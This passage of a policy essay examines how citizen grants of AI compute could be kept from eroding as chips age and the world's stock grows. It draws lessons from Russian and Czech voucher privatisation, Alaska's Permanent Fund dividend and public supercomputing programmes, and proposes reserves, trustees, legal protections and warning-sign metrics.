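Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control they give people. Ranking them by how well they renew themselves almost reverses the order, because physical control applies to a particular machine, and every machine ages. A holding that renews itself is a claim on machines that do not exist yet, so someone else has to build them and hand over the holder's share, year after year.

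Chips owned outright lose their share gradually and with near certainty, whereas a percentage claim may lose nothing for years and then lose everything in a week if a government repeals the law or a company refuses to pay. If the claim had a fixed chance of failing completely each year, that chance would have to reach about 17% before the average result after five years was as bad as owning chips with a full reserve, and about 50% before it was as bad as owning chips with no reserve.

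These figures favour claims for anyone who cares about the average, such as a pension fund with many other investments. They are less persuasive for a clinic, which can plan around a shrinking share of the world's compute but cannot manage with no computers. They are least persuasive for people who want compute as protection against a powerful state or company, because the claim is most likely to fail when that state or company turns against them, which is when they need it.

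### Mixed designs

A town granted 100 H100s could keep 40 at home, in five servers, and exchange the other 60 for $1.2 million of shares in a fund. It would keep 40 because 39 are enough to run a chatbot for 20,000 people. In this example, the fund rents out chips, earns 45% a year and reinvests the earnings. Electricity, space, repairs and staff for the local servers cost about $215,000 a year, at the costs assumed for the 2023 server.

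If residents pay the local running costs through their taxes, at about $11 each, the fund can reinvest all its earnings. After five years in which the world's stock doubles annually, the town has about a quarter of its original share, nearly all of it in the fund. It would have kept 39% if all 100 chips had earned money for the fund, but it would have had no chatbot. If it had kept all 100 at home and had no fund, it would have kept 3%. If the fund has to pay the local running costs, the town keeps only 9% of its share, and the fund runs out of money in the tenth year.

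The main advantage is that the two parts tend to fail for different reasons. If the fund stops paying, the town still has its own machines and can run the models it has already downloaded. If a fire or a faulty component destroys the local machines, the fund can buy others. The drawback is that both parts are small. Forty chips give the town no bargaining power, and its votes in the fund have little effect unless many towns vote together.

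Bostrom suggests a different mixture, which adds a physical switch to shares. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, no country could halt them alone, but six could by withholding their messages, because only three would arrive. Bostrom offers this as a way for foreign investors to resist an American seizure of the company. The keys would belong to governments, so citizens would have a say only through their governments.

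The switch would apply to new machines as well as old ones, so the holders' control would not shrink as hardware aged, as it does with chips in a town hall. But an attacker or a software fault could trigger the switch and shut down hospitals, banks and everything else that depended on those data centres. The company would also have to fit the switch to every data centre it built. If it stopped doing so while its fleet doubled each year, the countries could halt only half of its machines after one year and a quarter after two.

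## Keeping renewal from being stopped, sold off or diverted

Bostrom's switch works only as long as the company keeps fitting it to new data centres. Other lasting forms of ownership similarly depend on a person or institution continuing to pay, deliver or give permission for years after the grant, and that person or institution may stop. The owners may also sell what they hold, or a government may spend money meant for new chips on something else.

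### Replacements fall due when owners may be weaker

The danger is greater if the owners lose bargaining power in the meantime. The argument below is an inference, because no country has yet handed out chips on a large scale or reached the point where most labour is worthless.

People win the grant while employers and governments still need their work, so threatening to strike gives them bargaining power. If a chip earns money for five to eight years after its model's launch, chips granted in 2026 will need replacing by the early or middle 2030s, and owners who want to keep their share will need new ones every year. If AI takes over more work in those years, strikes will do less and less economic damage. When the owners ask for replacements, they may have little bargaining power beyond the old chips they still own.

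A treasury may have to pay for the new chips, a few companies design and make them, and governments decide who may import them and who gets a grid connection. Anyone who can refuse to provide or approve the replacements can also set terms, such as a long hosting contract or control of the owners' votes. Whoever controls the replacements would then hold the power that the grant was meant to limit.

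Withholding new chips is also easier than confiscating old ones. A court can order a company to return a stolen chip, but a late delivery or a postponed budget rarely looks like theft. If the world's stock grows 2.7-fold and 1% of chips fail each year, an owner who receives no new chips loses 63% of its share in one year and 87% in two. If the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, the owner loses 34% in one year and 56% in two.

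Trammell and Ho advise using the available ways of distributing control before fewer of them are politically feasible. But the best reply to this argument for acting early is their own point about transfers to the elderly and others whose labour earns little, because governments have renewed those transfers every year for generations.

The reply makes a total cut-off look less likely, but it applies less well to chips than to pensions, because pensioners have working relatives and most voters expect to be old one day. Pensioners can also spend their money in any shop, while chip owners would have to buy replacements from a handful of companies, some of which may be the ones whose power the grant was supposed to check.

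### What Russians and Czechs did with their vouchers

After communism, several governments gave ordinary people a one-time claim on the country's capital. In August 1992, Russia issued vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles each, which people could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reported a survey of 1,201 people in 1994, shortly before the vouchers expired. Thirty percent had sold theirs, 28% had put them into investment funds and 18% into companies. Another 12% had given them away, and 12% said they would do nothing with them. Sellers had received as little as 3,600 roubles in summer 1993. Vouchers traded at 42,000 the following March, though inflation explains some of the difference.

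In the World Bank volume *Russia*, Lieberman and Nellis (1995) counted about 40 million shareholders by June 1994, out of 144 million people who took part in the country's privatisation programme. The programme had moved 12,000 to 14,000 companies into private ownership in under three years, which its organisers regarded as a triumph. They had won over managers and workers by offering them free or cheap shares in their own companies, so insiders got most of the ownership.

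Outsiders got much less for the same voucher. According to Galbi Think's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but received only 5.7% of the shares. The funds had to bid in open auctions, where prices were far higher than in the closed sales to insiders. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey of 148 of these funds by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, found that they had little influence over the companies they part-owned. A compute voucher could fail in the same way if citizens had to bid for chips in open auctions while data-centre operators bought theirs at cost.

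Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, who had supported rapid privatisation, concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that it probably leads managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves on a massive scale unless a country already has good institutions to stop them.

The Czech programme gave insiders no special favours. Any adult citizen could buy a booklet of voucher points for about $35 and bid for shares in two waves, or hand the points to a fund. Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues (1997), in *Mass Privatization, Distributive Politics, and Popular Support for Reform*, analysed a survey of 1,459 Czechs from January 1996. About 53% of participants had not sold any shares. A table from the survey, *Participation in Voucher Privatization*, shows that 19% had sold them all. Czechs therefore held on to their capital better than Russians did, although the Russian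 survey asked about vouchers and the Czech one about shares.

Control became concentrated even where people did not sell. *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) reports that funds received 72% of the vouchers in the first wave, and that funds run by ten management companies received 67% of those. Ten companies therefore controlled about 48% of all the vouchers soon after a distribution in which everyone could buy the same number of points. Harvard Capital and Consulting, which led the funds' aggressive marketing, attracted people by promising ten times their money after a year.

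Many Czechs believe that fund managers then looted the companies, a practice known as tunnelling. Šuterová compared the share prices of 149 funds with the Prague stock market from 1993 to 1999 and found that most had moved with the market, so she considers tunnelling the exception. But the comparison would not detect widespread tunnelling, because managers who stripped assets from many companies would have pulled down the market as well as their own funds. She also had prices for fewer than a third of the Czech funds, and 27 of the 149 had been involved in fraud.

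The Czech survey gives some reason to hope that owners will defend a scheme. People who took part in both waves and kept their shares were nearly 50% more likely to be strongly satisfied with economic reform, compared with about 25% for taking part alone. People who got back property that the communists had seized, mostly farmland and forest, were also about 25% more likely to support reform. Earle and colleagues controlled for income, age and education, but people who already liked markets may have been keener to keep their shares.

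These cases are good evidence about selling and delegating, but poor evidence about depreciation. A company can use its profits to replace its machines, so a Czech who kept a share for ten years could still own part of a working business, whereas a chip kept that long is nearly worthless. Recipients in the 1990s also had to value unfamiliar companies during an economic collapse, while a town that owns a chip can look up what it rents for. But if the owner sells during a shortage, the highest bidder would probably be one of the companies that already own most of the world's compute.

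### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund has lasted half a century. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain state revenues into it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026) puts the total paid at close to $32 billion, or $54,000 for someone who received every payment.

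From 1983 to 2015 a formula in state law set the amount of the dividend. In 2016, facing a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money, which cut the dividend from more than $2,000 to $1,022, as the Juneau Empire reported. A senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including the governor's veto, and that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" (quoted in the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*).

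The formula is still in statute, but legislators don't have to follow it. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Keithley calculates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the formula would have paid about $3,900. Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but even a much lower estimate would leave a large gap. Many lawmakers support a smaller dividend because they consider the formula unaffordable (Fortune, 2025). The fund now pays for 50 to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, so a larger dividend would mean less for schools and health care, or new taxes.

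Alaskans had every ordinary form of political power when this happened. They could vote, their work was needed and every resident family stood to lose. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, so voters did keep some leverage. The record suggests that a popular yearly payment can last for decades and still shrink by two-thirds.

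A similar cut would do more damage to a chip scheme. When Alaska cuts the dividend, residents lose income, but the fund still owns about $83 billion of investments. If a legislature cuts the money for new chips, citizens' share of the world's compute shrinks. Suppose citizens hold 1% of the world's compute and are due 1% of all new compute, and the total stock doubles every year. If the legislature gave them only 31% of the new compute they were due, the fraction of the promised dividend that Alaskans received in 2026, their share would fall to about 0.4% within three years, even if no chips failed.

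The Alaska fund has a closer parallel to chip renewal in the yearly transfer the state makes to protect the fund's principal from inflation. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* describes this transfer as essential to preserve the principal's purchasing power, but it too depends on the legislature. At 3% inflation, missing one year's transfer reduces the principal's real value by about 3%, whereas a chip fund that misses a year of renewal loses about a third of its money value at the current rate of price decline.

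### How public computing programmes replace their machines

Governments already own AI chips, mostly for research, and have had to decide how to replace them. The 2023 plan for America's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) budgeted for renewal, proposing $2.6 billion over six years, including $750 million for new resources every two years. The programme began in January 2024 as a much smaller pilot. Federal agencies and companies contributed the computing time, so researchers' access depended on whether those donors kept contributing. In August 2026 Goodman still described the federal effort as "nascent".

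New York's Empire AI, a computing centre for the state's universities and research institutes, started in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. The state promised up to $275 million of that and added $90 million in 2025 to expand the centre. Each top-up like this needs a new political decision.

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, had a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and pays up to half the cost of its largest machines. In December 2024, two and a half years after Finland's LUMI supercomputer was inaugurated, EuroHPC chose a project to succeed it. The new machine is planned for around 2027, which implies a life of about five years for LUMI. Shared funding gives several governments a stake in a successor, but it also means that they have to agree to fund it.

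Even a large public purchase buys only a small share of the world's compute. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, is a €500 million supercomputer in Germany that opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. It made up roughly 0.12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and would make up about 0.05% by the end of 2026.

Britain has the clearest case of a government interrupting plans for a successor machine. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that it said its predecessor had never funded. They included £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for researchers. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. The government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

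The project survived the ten-month gap, but the same money would have bought a share of the world's stock about 30% smaller at the end of the gap than at the start, if the stock tripled each year while price-performance doubled, as roughly happened in that period. The AI Research Resource kept growing in the meantime. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 chips at a cost of £225 million. Britain also set a target to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030. Over five years, that would fall behind a world stock that doubled annually, which amounts to 32-fold growth, but it would gain on one that grew 13-fold.

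France has renewed its Jean Zay supercomputer in stages. Léobet and colleagues report that its fourth extension, installed in 2024, added 1,456 H100s, while the power and cooling systems stayed the same as in 2020. They assume that the power equipment lasts 25 years and the cooling system 20, so both can serve several generations of chips. Because the centre adds chips every few years, one cancelled purchase does not leave it without modern chips. It still relies on the state to pay for each extension.

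These programmes exist to support research, and none guarantees its users a fixed share of the world's compute. Their users are scientists whose work governments want. Both conditions should make it easier for states to keep renewing public chips, yet the American plan shrank and the British one stopped for most of a year.

### Paying for renewal in advance

The most direct answer to the timing problem is to collect the money for replacements while people can still demand it. The amount depends heavily on what the owners want to preserve. The table shows how much a town with $2 million of chips would have to set aside on the first day if the money earned 5% a year. These original calculations cover chips, not servers, buildings or electricity.

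| Aim | Assumptions | Money to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the full capacity once, after six years | Price-performance rises 49% a year | $140,000 |
| Replace the full capacity once, after six years | Price-performance rises only 6% a year | $1.05 million |
| Hold the share of world compute for five years | Stock doubles yearly, price-performance rises 49%, all rent goes into new chips | $3.8 million |
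| Hold the share of world compute for five years | The same, but the chips earn no rent | $11.2 million |

A fixed capacity is cheap to protect because new chips with the same performance should cost only about 9% of the original price after six years. The town could buy $1.86 million of chips instead of $2 million, keep the other $140,000 in reserve and probably never need outside money to replace them. A cautious town would save more, since price-performance might stop improving. Maintaining a share of compute for five years costs more than the original grant, even when the chips earn rent, so grants will rarely include the money for it.

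A council short of cash can also borrow from the reserve and promise to pay it back, so a trustee outside the council's control should hold the money. The trustee should avoid investing much of it in AI companies, because a crash in AI shares could deplete the reserve just when used chips are cheap.

### Rules that other people find hard to break

An automatic formula spares the owners a political fight every year, but Alaska's experience suggests that an ordinary law is not enough, since later legislators can ignore it. The payment has to reach the trustee before the yearly budget begins. The state then cannot use the money in an emergency, and a formula that keeps the share constant can become ruinously expensive. The town's bill for holding its share doubled every year when the world's stock tripled. A fixed portion of new chips is easier to sustain because it rises only when builders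 are buying more.

Constitutional protection is stronger. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, which has survived, but not the dividend, which lawmakers have cut. In April 2024 the state House rejected an amendment that would have guaranteed the dividend, the Juneau Empire reported, so this protection is hard to add once a government depends on the money. Constitutional text is also hard to change, so it should promise a share of total compute rather than a number of H100-hours, and let an independent office decide how to measure that share. Even with this protection, a court that orders a government to pay for hardware cannot force a foreign factory to deliver it.

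Limits on sale are meant to prevent sell-offs like that of 30% of the Russian vouchers. Trammell and Ho mention rules against selling granted assets or borrowing against future payments, similar to the American ban on borrowing against social security. Such rules hurt people who need cash for an emergency, and they make chips less useful as collateral. They also have to allow renewal, for example by letting a trustee sell old chips only if the proceeds go towards new ones. A ban on sale would achieve little if owners could still sign a 20-year lease or give away their votes permanently.

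The Czech case suggests limiting managers too. Czech law barred one management company's funds from together owning more than 20% of a business, but it did not stop ten management companies from gathering nearly half the vouchers. A chip scheme could cap the share of all citizens' holdings that one manager runs. The Czech limit also meant that a fund that paid to improve a business received at most a fifth of the gain. A cap on total holdings would avoid that problem but lose some economies of scale.

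Buying from several suppliers makes it harder to stop renewal by refusing to sell chips, but it requires maintaining software for different kinds of chip and giving up part of the discount for large orders. The pool of 100 towns that had to spend $230 million on new chips would pay about $23 million more if splitting its order halved a 20% discount. Using several suppliers also gives only partial protection, because competing designers mostly use the same Taiwanese manufacturer. A stockpile would cover a short interruption, but unused chips lose about a third of their value in a year and earn nothing.

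Which safeguards are worth paying for depends on the aim. A town that wants a fixed capacity can get most of the protection it needs from a reserve, a trustee and a building it controls. Citizens who want to maintain a share of compute need a continuing claim on new chips, so they depend much more on constitutional rules and on institutions willing to enforce them.

### Warning signs

Renewal can fail for several years before owners notice, because old chips keep working. An observer could track the measures below. The thresholds are judgements based on the calculations and cases above, not established standards.

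| Measure | How to calculate it | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Average chip age | Years since purchase, weighted by capacity | It rises by a full year every year, so nobody is buying |
| Reserve cover | Reserve divided by the expected cost of the next replacement | It is lower than the fraction of the chips' planned life already used |
| Share of world compute | Owners' running compute divided by the world's running compute | It falls for two years in a row in a scheme meant to hold a share |
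| Payment record | Money or chips received divided by the amount the rule promised | It stays below 100%; for Alaska's 2026 dividend it was about 31% |
| Delivery gap | Owners' waiting time minus that of the largest buyers | It grows from one order to the next |
| Sales and pledges | Portion of the holding that owners have sold, leased long-term or pledged to lenders | It rises while the reserve shrinks |
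| Concentration of control | Portion of all holdings run by the ten largest managers | It approaches the 48% of the first Czech wave |

The average age of a citizens' fleet needs to be compared with that of the global stock. If the global stock grows steadily 2.7-fold a year, its average unit of capacity is about one year old. With 1.5-fold growth, the average is about two and a half years. A citizens' fleet with an average age of four years would be much older than the global average in either case, although that might be acceptable for a clinic.

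The payment record and the delivery gap are probably the earliest signals, since a missed payment or a late order comes before any fall in the share. The office that publishes them should be independent of the treasury, the suppliers and the managers, who could all have reasons to make renewal look healthier than it is. It should also report total capacity alongside average age, because owners who sell their oldest chips without replacing them lower the fleet's average age but also reduce its capacity.
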